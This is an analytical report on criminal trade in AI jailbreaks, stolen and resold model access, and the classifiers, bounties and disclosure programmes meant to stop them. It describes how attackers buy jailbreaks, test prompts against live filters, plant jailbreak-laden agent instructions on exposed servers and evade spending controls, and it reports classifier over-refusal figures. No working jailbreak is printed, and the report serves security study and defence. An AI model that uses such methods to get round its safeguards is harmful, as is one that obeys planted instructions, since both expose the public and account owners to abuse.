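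The tool uses Claude Opus 4.8 for the most serious flaws and the Chinese model GLM-5 to write reports on how to exploit what it finds. It also includes 14 conventional scanning programs. Trim promised a finished report on any website in under ten minutes, offered free access to the first 50 testers, and named partners who would help make money from the tool. Trim also said the Claude key came from a Telegram reseller and cost $4.

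In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, Maor (2026) treats the case as a shift from sharing knowledge to selling a product. Maor works for Cato Networks, which found the posts. Sharing first makes commercial sense because a jailbreak loses value once the developer blocks it. Trim may have given up little by publishing in March while gaining a reputation among people who could become customers in June.

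But most of the evidence for what the tool can do comes from Trim's own advertisement. The 14 scanning programs would work without Claude, and legitimate security professionals use them too, so it is unclear how much the jailbreak adds. It is also unclear how many of the 50 testers would have paid for the tool.

### Jailbreaks for the newest models

Other sellers offer only the jailbreak. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports that on 8 June 2026 a Telegram user claimed to have one for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. ZeroFox found no prices for this offer. A member of the forum Exploit said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram channels and bots.

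Anthropic released Fable 5 the next day. On 10 June, a member of another forum, ReHub, claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt and used weaknesses in it to get around the model's limits on security topics. The member posted the full jailbreak, with a demonstration, for others on the forum to use.

The claim may be true, but obtaining a system prompt falls far short of defeating Fable 5's safeguards, because an input that gets the main model to comply does not turn off the classifiers around it. Someone who bought access through an intermediary might also never see Anthropic's notice that an older model had answered, and could mistake that answer for a successful jailbreak of Fable 5.

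By 16 June, ZeroFox had found no offers on Telegram for a Fable 5 jailbreak. This is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because the American export order had taken the model offline only days after its release. Sellers had little time to prepare a product before then, and afterwards they had no model to sell access to.

### Signs of a maturing trade

The security companies that follow this market say it is becoming more businesslike. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) lists subscriptions, private support channels, members-only groups and promises to keep fewer records of what customers ask. Entry-level plans cost a few dozen dollars, and the most elaborate systems can cost thousands.

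Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since the start of 2026, more forum members have advertised for AI specialists, including prompt engineers, who are skilled at wording requests to a model. Two newcomers who offered cheap access to several commercial models quickly attracted endorsements. The seller of the tool Apex AI ran competitions with $50 prizes for useful programs. Other members had complained about this seller to the forums' arbitrators, who also handle disputes over crypting, and all the complaints appeared to have been settled.

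These are signs of a market with repeat customers and rules, but they are weak evidence that the products work. Sophos did not test the claims, and endorsements of a new seller may come from friends or the seller's other accounts. Rapid7 itself warns against treating the market as stable. It describes many of the smaller brands as "scam-of-the-month" services and thinks sellers often change names to recover from a failure or takedown.

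### Ordinary models at inflated prices

After a leak in 2026, the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the source code of one criminal chatbot service. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the service used an ordinary downloadable model from Mistral, with instructions to play the part of an AI without restrictions. The model based its answers on published articles about cybersecurity. The service's advertisements had promised automatic scanning and viruses that rewrite themselves, but neither feature existed.

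More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. Access to services of this type sells for $60 to $700. If each of the 200 paid $60 once, the seller made $12,000 from a service that customers could have put together from free parts.

Other sellers deliver nothing. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reports that the seller of FraudGPT, another of the 2023 brands, cheated several people who tried to buy access. Cisco Talos thinks frauds like this are one reason many criminals prefer to jailbreak mainstream models themselves.

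Fraud is common in the older crypting market too. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of crypting sellers on the forum Exploit, found that a significant fraction refused to provide tests, disappeared after payment, invented reviews or failed to deliver what they had advertised. Crypting has still survived for more than 15 years, so a market can last despite a high rate of fraud.

Customers of a crypting service can run the file through a scanner and count the detections, which is an imperfect test but one independent of the seller. A chatbot's customers can see at once whether it will answer a forbidden question, but they have no similar way to check the quality of the answer. An experienced programmer could test the code, but beginners, who are the most likely to want such a service, often could not and might be satisfied with a confidently worded summary of public articles.

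### What forum members discuss

Most of the companies quoted so far sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides an academic check. It uses 97,895 threads that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025, drawn from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums. Computer analysis sorted the threads by topic. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later added data up to July 2026.

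The researchers found a lot of curiosity about criminal chatbots but few satisfied customers. Most threads contained requests for free access or speculation about how AI would change hacking. Members who had tried the products often complained that the code worked only if the user already knew how to fix it. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had used these chatbots successfully, either to learn or to produce working tools. The developers of one widely reported service eventually wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could do as well with a known jailbreak.

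Discussion of these products has declined since early 2024, but Ciancaglini and Sancho described the market as thriving at the end of 2025. Both could be true if fewer sellers were serving customers who no longer needed to discuss the products. Hughes and colleagues interpret a similar decline in threads about AI-written web articles as a sign that the methods had started to work and members had stopped sharing their experiences. But those threads had included reports of success before they declined, while few threads about criminal chatbots had.

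Interest moved to jailbreaking mainstream models, which was fairly easy at first. From late 2024, members complained that methods were hard to find and usually lasted from a few days to a week. By 2026, the jailbreaks they shared had become more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards work better than critics claim. Individual jailbreaks still succeed, but the constant repairs add enough cost and trouble to discourage large-scale use.

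Many criminals also do not need a jailbreak. In January 2026, forum members began using Claude in large numbers for programming, mainly to write the routine code that any online business needs. A model has no obvious reason to refuse such requests, so only some of the criminals who use AI are in the market for jailbreaks.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from forums anyone can join, while more capable groups may talk only in private. Somebody who has found a profitable method also has a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that successful methods in cybercrime usually lead to tutorials and tools for sale, which they would have expected to see. That is a good argument about beginners, who buy the tutorials, but a weaker one about a skilled group that keeps its jailbreaks for its own use.

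### Comparison with testing and crypting services

Criminal chatbots are sold by subscription in almost the same way as antivirus evasion services, and they also need regular upkeep. A jailbreak tends to last a few days, which is similar to how often Caballero and colleagues saw criminals replace their malware files. Some crypting sellers commit to a repair time, but Rapid7 reports only general promises of priority support from AI sellers. A buyer who pays monthly for a jailbreak that lasts a week depends heavily on those promises.

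Resale, a feature of the antivirus evasion market, has also returned with criminal chatbots. Kriminal lets customers connect its model to ordinary programming tools, much as Scan4You's API let the Citadel toolkit scan files. Trim bought access from one reseller and built a product to sell to others. Each extra intermediary takes a share of the money and makes it harder for customers to know which model they are using. Hughes and colleagues saw notably more sellers in 2026 taking payment for resold Claude access that did not exist.

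Reputation works less well than it did for crypting, because no service like AVCheck or KleenScan publishes test results that buyers and sellers both accept. Sellers offer screenshots, free trials and endorsements instead. An independent service could test jailbreaks against the major models, but it would have to send every jailbreak to the developers' own servers, so it could not offer the confidentiality that Scan4You advertised.

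Unlike crypting services, chatbot sellers also need working accounts with the developers whose models they resell. A seller with many customers sends large numbers of forbidden requests through those accounts. If the developer closes the accounts, the seller has to find more before the chatbot can answer anyone, even if the jailbreak still works.

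## The trade in stolen and resold AI accounts

Closing an account only hurts people who can't easily get another. If a developer bans accounts for misuse or for testing jailbreaks, attackers need replacements, preferably ones that investigators would trace to someone else. These bans have therefore created a market for stolen and resold accounts. Its customers include criminals, but also many people who buy only because the official service costs too much or doesn't operate in their country.

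Someone using a stolen account or API key normally faces the same refusals and classifiers as its owner, but the owner gets the bill and the ban. A criminal who wants forbidden help from a commercial model therefore needs both a jailbreak and an account, and sellers of criminal chatbots supply the two together.

### How stolen access reaches buyers

LLMjacking means using stolen credentials or exposed servers to run AI models at someone else's expense. The security company Sysdig, which coined the term, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024. The thieves took cloud credentials from companies they had broken into, then checked which AI services they could use with them.

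Thieves can get many keys without a break-in, because programmers sometimes publish code without removing them. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) summarises what Google and its incident-response company, Mandiant, found when they investigated such thefts. In several cases, the attackers switched on the cloud provider's AI services, which the victim had never used.

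Some sellers pool stolen keys behind a proxy, a server that forwards each customer's requests using whichever key still works. Google calls these services "LLM Mixers". One of them ran up almost $1 million in charges for a single victim while selling unlimited access for about $60 a month. It was probably Jet Night, which *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes as a service with a $60 unlimited plan that Google believes runs on stolen keys. Raising $1 million at that price would take more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions, so the seller's income, as with Scan4You, is a poor guide to the damage.

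The charges can also build up quickly. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and in one case attackers made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or more than 17 a second. A person can't type requests that fast, so those victims were probably paying for an automated service with many customers, or for software agents.

Different people may handle each stage of the trade. Techzine describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign that Pillar Security discovered, in which three connected groups found exposed AI servers, confirmed they worked and sold access to them. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. Microsoft had already described a similar division of labour in a network it sued a year earlier.

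### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. The keys gave access to Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. The thieves had taken keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the thieves collected credentials exposed in public sources, but Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the same day, says the company does not know exactly how they obtained all the keys.

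Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software, and providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often at several levels of service and price. A user typed a description of an image into a program, and a proxy sent the description to Microsoft using a stolen key. Users made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

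The program also showed users when Microsoft's filters had rejected a request. According to the complaint, this helped the defendants work out how to get around the filters. Unlike an offline scanner, the program let them test against the live service, and the legitimate account holders paid for each attempt. Microsoft could still see the requests, but they appeared to come from those customers.

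Microsoft sued ten people it could not yet name in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. By 10 January 2025 the judge had authorised it to seize a website it considered essential to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Its claims about the four are allegations in a civil suit. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

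The suit was a good way to gather information. Microsoft first sued ten unnamed defendants and named four ten weeks later, with help from some members of the network. After the seizure, those members speculated about one another's identities in channels that Microsoft was monitoring, and several suspected members emailed its lawyers to blame others. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. The suit also had a drawback for the lawyers, because other members posted their personal details and photographs online.

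Microsoft also calls the action a powerful deterrent, but the evidence for that is weaker. People who panic in a chat channel may still resume their activity a month later, and Microsoft published no figures on stolen keys or prohibited images before and after the seizure. The network had made its software publicly available, so anyone with a copy and new keys could presumably start again.

Stolen keys made the legal argument simpler than in the Scan4You case, which depended on what the operators intended. Using another company's key without permission is unauthorised access to a computer, whatever the user does with it. Microsoft is suing three users on that basis, although they apparently made nothing that broke its content rules.

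### Buyers who want a discount

Those three were among the seven users Microsoft described in its complaint. Even a service designed to get round filters therefore attracted people who may only have wanted free access. The seven aren't a fair sample of the network's customers, because Microsoft chose whom to sue. The larger figures published in 2026 seldom separate people who wanted free access from those who wanted to get round the filters.

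The best-known figure for this trade is a discount of up to 97%, which Google's researchers found on criminal markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It comes from a September 2026 Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google Threat Intelligence Group, as summarized in Chinese by IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost $200 a month, so the largest discount would bring one down to $6.

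Because AI companies look for misuse and close accounts, some sellers promise a free replacement if an account is banned, much as crypting sellers replace a disguise that has stopped working. The guarantee moves the risk of a ban from the customer to the seller, who can spread it over many customers.

The price gives some idea of how much that risk costs. A seller who charged $6 for a month and had to replace the account twice would need three accounts, and would lose money if they cost more than $2 each. So if anyone offers the guarantee at the lowest price, either bans are rare or new accounts cost the seller almost nothing. Stolen accounts can be very cheap, as the $4 Claude key behind Trim's scanner shows. But 97% is the largest discount Google found, and a guaranteed account may cost much more.

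Prices are almost the same in a market that mostly serves ordinary software developers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, and services called relays fill the gap by forwarding requests from there. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays and found median discounts of up to 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan. At September's exchange rate that was about $63, or two cents for each dollar of official usage. (Lenhard gives a rate of $0.13, which seems to be an amount in yuan with a dollar sign in front of it.)

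The buyer of an AI account sold at 3% of the official price could therefore be a ransomware group or a programmer in Shanghai. The same seller could easily supply both without knowing which was which.

Relays can operate openly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in one Beijing office building who advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram, take payment through WeChat or Alipay, and pass requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. About six of the building's tenants are in this business, according to one occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

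Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the whole trade. Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) puts the number at just over 10,800 in its summary. The headline and the summary presumably count different things, but anyone who quotes only one could be off by a factor of seven.

Besides getting cheap programming help, some Chinese customers use the answers of American models to train their own, which is called distillation. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value is tied to an ordinary currency. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal in the days after American companies released new models. Chainalysis says its data can't confirm why. Companies that distil models would want the newest one quickly,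 but so would other customers who had heard about the release.

Sellers get much of their supply without stealing keys. Willison (2026), commenting on Lenhard's findings, lists free trials, unprotected customer-support chatbots, stolen credit cards and payments that the buyer later reverses. Many relays run legitimate open-source software. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* distinguishes crimes, such as card theft, from activities that only break a provider's terms of service. A relay that pays for its accounts and resells them at a small mark-up may only be breaking those terms, but one that sells at 3% of the official price has probably cheated somebody.

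Some resellers have cheated their customers. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany audited 17 proxy services and found that many had substituted one model for another. A service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test on which the real model scored almost 84%. The discount is therefore smaller than it appears, because the buyer is getting a cheaper product. Proxies also harvest their customers' data, according to Tom's Hardware, and their operators can read whatever passes through, including the prompts of criminals who use a proxy to hide from OpenAI or Anthropic.

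### Exposed servers and criminal use

Criminals are easier to identify among people who break into AI servers directly. Many companies run models on their own machines or operate a gateway that connects their staff to paid accounts, and some leave these open to the internet. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy of this kind set up by the security company Symantec. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for working models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files, so the total measures searching rather than successful theft.

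One group went further and sent the decoy complete instructions for an AI agent to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software to mine cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The instructions also included a jailbreak, so the group wanted to get past the model's safeguards as well as get free computing power. Using a stranger's server also prevented any developer from tracing the work to the group's own account and banning it.

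Symantec's decoy worked because thieves cannot tell who runs the server they are using. The group revealed its whole plan to Symantec, much as Scan4You's customers had revealed their new domains to Trend Micro. Attackers who use stolen access to hide from the developer have to trust an unknown server, and defenders can set up as many of those as they like.

Hultquist also described groups, some of them working for governments, that break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there. Because these groups take only computing power from the victim, commercial developers' safeguards and account enforcement don't affect them.

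On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre linked resold AI access to actual attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

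The word "or" leaves open how much the resellers contributed. If most attackers used downloadable models, closing every reseller would make little difference. The agency also said the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The resellers seem to matter mainly because they make attacks cheaper to repeat. Hultquist also raises cost, noting that defenders need AI too and pay full price for it.

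### Identity checks

Anthropic now asks some Claude users for photo identification and a live selfie. This should make bans more effective, because a banned person would need a new identity as well as a new email address. ChinaTalk reports that sellers already use AI to produce false documents and faces, and that when this fails, agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit real people to complete the check.

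A check that people can evade may still make the trade less profitable. Tom's Hardware compares the recruitment with an earlier black market in iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, which sold for under $30. If a verified identity for an AI account cost $30, a seller who needed a new one after every ban could not charge $6 a month. Sharing each account among many customers would spread the cost, but the extra activity would make the account easier to notice.

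Identity checks require honest users to give up some privacy, and some of those users don't have the right documents. People who sell their faces or identity papers take a risk they may not understand, because the developer's records will connect them with whatever the buyer does. The checks also do little about stolen keys, since the victim has already passed them.

### Verified access for security work

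Security professionals ask models many of the same questions as criminals, and the hacking frameworks that worried the British agency began as tools for authorised testing. A developer therefore often can't tell from a request alone whether the user has permission. Under a verified-access programme, the developer checks who its customers are and what they do, then allows them work that it refuses to everyone else. OpenAI did this when it restricted its most advanced cybersecurity features to selected testers.

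In an older example, Microsoft restricted who could use Azure OpenAI and gave full control over the content filters only to customers it had approved separately. The thieves in the Storm-2139 case got around the eligibility rules with customers' keys, although it is unclear from the complaint whether any of those customers had permission to relax the filters. An approved account is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one, so it needs better protection than a single key that a programmer can publish by accident.

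The main benefit of verified access is that it gives honest testers a reason not to use jailbreaks. Developers can then treat jailbreaks from unverified accounts as more suspicious and set stricter public filters without stopping legitimate work by verified testers. This disadvantages honest people who are hard to verify, such as students, hobbyists, and researchers in small firms or in countries the developer does not serve. Criminals may also apply. The ransomware group Nitrogen bought genuine security products by posing as real companies, and a similar application to an AI developer might sometimes succeed.

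### Spending limits and lockouts

Google and Mandiant recommend that account owners take measures such as capping spending, limiting which models a key can use, and requiring phishing-resistant multifactor login. Caps can be very effective against the fastest thefts. A victim losing $100,000 a day loses about $4,200 an hour, so a $1,000 cap that took effect at once would stop the charges after about 15 minutes, long before the monthly invoice arrived.

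Caps also interrupt legitimate work. A shop whose customer-service model reaches its limit on a busy Saturday loses the service when it needs it most. An alert leaves the service running, but somebody has to recognise the spending as abnormal, and Hultquist points out that companies which have just adopted AI expect their use to jump. An alert for the first use of an AI service avoids most of this difficulty, because in the cases where attackers switched on services that the victim had never used, there was no normal use to confuse with the theft.

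One attacker in Mandiant's cases tried to evade such controls by repeatedly creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud, and watched the billing page to see how much the victim was paying. Limits on individual accounts would do little to stop this, but a limit on the whole company's spending would still work.

### Lawsuits and the resellers in China

Microsoft's remedy against Storm-2139 is harder to apply to relays. An American court can order the seizure of a website with a US-managed domain, but a seller who advertises on Taobao can open another shop. Dagher and colleagues argue that Washington already has the tools to act against the resellers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the Commerce Department has introduced a new rule and that American AI companies are clamping down on the methods Chinese developers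 have relied on.

Such a campaign could succeed against distillation and do little about crime. Chinese AI companies need a very large number of answers from the best models, and they have reputations, offices and investors to protect, whereas a criminal may need only one working account for an afternoon. If a crackdown closed most of the relays, the remaining sellers could charge more, and buyers who only wanted a discount would be the first to leave. A larger share of the accounts still on sale would then go to buyers who want to conceal what they are doing.

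## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers under repeated attack

A criminal with a jailbreak and a stolen account still has to get past the developer's classifiers. Anthropic has described its classifiers in two papers and reported what happened when people spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. The papers are unusually detailed about how a hosted safeguard holds up under the kind of repeated testing that Scan4You sold to malware authors.

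### Training from written rules

Anthropic's classifiers start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals or scaling up their production.

A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. Software then translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks. Anthropic also includes harmless material from contractors, so that the classifiers learn what not to block. Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating a new training set, whereas an antivirus company can't write a signature until somebody sends it the malware.

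In the original design, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful and stopped the answer if the estimate rose above a cut-off. The user kept whatever had already appeared, so stopping an answer late was only partly useful.

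### The first trial

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in a trial it published in January 2025. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

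The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the classifiers, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

One reported attack at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a programming error in the software around the classifier. The error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

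Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, which is low pay for skilled security work. Participants also had little reason to improve answers that had reached the half-score mark. The trial therefore shows more about moderately motivated people than about an attacker with a large budget. However, Anthropic helped the attackers by telling them how the system was built and, after a first submission, which answers had passed. Anthropic also thinks that many high-scoring answers were less useful than they looked, because participants had learned to satisfy the grader.

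A bigger limitation is that this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Refusing that much makes a classifier harder to evade, just as blocking 44% of files would make an antivirus product harder to evade.

Anthropic then trained a more practical version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 conversations it sampled. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the trial's participants spent their thousands of hours testing an earlier version, and the new version's rules covered only chemical weapons. With the trial's wider rules, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

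Anthropic argues that even an imperfect safeguard can make a long project much harder. In its simplified illustration, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project needs detailed answers at ten independent steps, the chance of success is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real attackers can do better by retrying a step or looking up the missing part elsewhere. The calculation applies best to people who lack the knowledge to fill the gaps.

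### The 2026 successor

Further testing did produce universal jailbreaks. In 695,000 attempts against a later system with the same two-classifier design, testers found 13 serious weaknesses, defined as attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of these attacks got such answers to all eight, and the testers reported that they took an average of 27 hours to find.

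One problem was that the second classifier judged an answer without seeing the request. The successor, published in January 2026, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the request and answer together. This was harder to defeat but increased the compute needed for the safeguards by 50%, so Anthropic put a check that uses less compute in front of it.

In the final design, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on signals that the model already produces as it writes, so it adds little computation. The probe scores all traffic and sends only the most suspicious 5.5% or so to the larger classifier. For that traffic, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Their mistakes tend to overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each catches attacks that the other misses. Outsiders can't build a copy of the probe to practise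 on, because it uses the internal signals of a model that only Anthropic has.

Anthropic compared four designs:

| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty testers | Traffic refused | Computing cost (original design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
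| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the classifiers use less compute. Assuming the original design still adds about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, the final design would add less than 1%.

The refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the final design's 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but in the table the original design's rate had already fallen to 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused slightly less often than the final one. These rates also include the refusals Anthropic wanted.

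The final design's security gain is harder to measure. Testers made 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. At the original design's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7. If attempts were independent, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate, so luck could explain the difference. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

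The number of universal jailbreaks found also depends on who is testing. Bounty testers found none for the third design in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme found at least one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

An attack that gets past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions correctly. When Anthropic applied two methods that attackers had used to avoid the classifiers, the score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. Crypting does not weaken malware in this way, but the gap between the two methods' scores suggests that attackers may find others that reduce the model's accuracy less.

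### What Anthropic gains from seeing the attempts

The trials did not include account enforcement. In the first trial, participants counted as active only if they had been blocked at least three times, whereas Anthropic would probably look into a customer who kept triggering the weapons classifier.

If Anthropic had closed an account after every 50 attempts, the 198,000 attempts on the final design would have used up 3,960 accounts. At the $4 that Trim quoted for a Claude key, those accounts would cost almost $16,000. But the tester who succeeded needed only 30 hours, which at the average pace of 114 attempts an hour would mean about 3,400 attempts, 69 accounts and $276. Attackers don't know in advance whether they will succeed, so most would have to be ready to spend much more.

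Both sums hold only if Anthropic can't connect the accounts. If it notices that they share a payment card, or that a new account is continuing what a banned one was doing, it can close many at once. Accounts that were free to replace then become expensive for the seller.

The developer can also train on these attempts, including the failed ones, and may recognise an attack before the attacker has finished developing it. Antivirus makers are in a similar position now that they see some of their attackers' tests.

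Blocking also gives the attacker information. A developer that has found a group's accounts may learn more by watching them for a while than by blocking them immediately, as Trend Micro could by leaving some of Scan4You's domains unblocked. Waiting is harder to justify if the group might get real help with a weapon in the meantime.

### Retraining as attacks change

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. They compare these detectors to antivirus software, since both have to block known attacks and, ideally, some new ones. Their data consist of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023.

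A detector trained on the first month and never retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. It missed about 4% over the whole period, with the cut-off set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests. Retraining it every week cut this to 0.3% at the same rate of false alarms.

The researchers trained each week's detector on new requests that the previous week's detector had labelled as jailbreaks or harmless. This worked as well as having people label every request, because most new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones for the existing detector to identify them.

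When a jailbreak differs too much from the training data, the detector labels it harmless, and the next version is trained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of automated attack absent from its training data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

They also built a monitor that tests what a jailbreak does, regardless of what it looks like. If a request has produced a harmful answer, the monitor tries the suspected jailbreak on ten other harmful questions to see whether it works on those. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. This is similar to running a suspicious file in a sandbox and has a similar drawback, because the model has already produced one harmful answer before the monitor starts. The monitor also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, so the researchers suggest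 using it to alert analysts.

The results for weekly retraining are probably optimistic. The researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, but a customer of Scan4You would have been trying to do so. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were also simulated uses of just 76 published prompts, chosen each day according to their popularity on a website, so the attacks were bound to change slowly. By late 2024, members of criminal forums were complaining that jailbreaks often lasted only a few days, so a weekly update would sometimes arrive after the attacker had moved on.

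*Rapid Response* (2024) had already proposed reacting to new attacks soon after they appear, instead of trying to build a defence that withstands them all. The defender takes a few examples of a new jailbreak, has a language model write many variants, and trains a classifier on them. In the paper's tests, the trained classifier greatly reduced the success of the attacks, including some unlike the examples, and refused only modestly more harmless requests. The variants were important for catching attacks the defender had not yet seen.

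Antivirus companies had the same problem with crypting, which alters each copy of a malicious file so that a signature for one copy misses the next. Generating variants of an attack can train the classifier to recognize what future versions are likely to have in common.

Updating a classifier can have wider side effects than adding a signature. A signature that matches one malware family normally doesn't affect other files, but retraining can change how a classifier handles requests unrelated to the attack. The developer has to check for this before each update, and a small increase in refusals could add up if it happened every week. Retraining also still requires old examples. When Piet and colleagues retrained on only half the data each week, misses rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

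Attackers get less warning when a hosted classifier is updated. Nobody can offer private alerts like Scan4You's, because attackers can only check whether a jailbreak still works by sending it to the developer again.

### Bounties and shared reports

A developer can respond only to attacks it knows about, and people who find attacks do not always have a good way to report them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from discussing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

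Such agreements keep a working jailbreak away from criminals. But if the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder may not be free to warn the other companies. The company that pays also decides how serious the finding is, and has a reason to understate it.

Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can take part without signing an agreement, publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. But it pays nothing, so it offers little to someone tempted to sell a jailbreak.

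Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google says such problems need long-term work and that people should use the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They are not neutral, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards for developers, but Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI doesn't depend on that argument.

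Companies have begun sharing information under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranged among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amazon, Microsoft and Google worked with Anthropic on its severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which should help companies agree on which reports are urgent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

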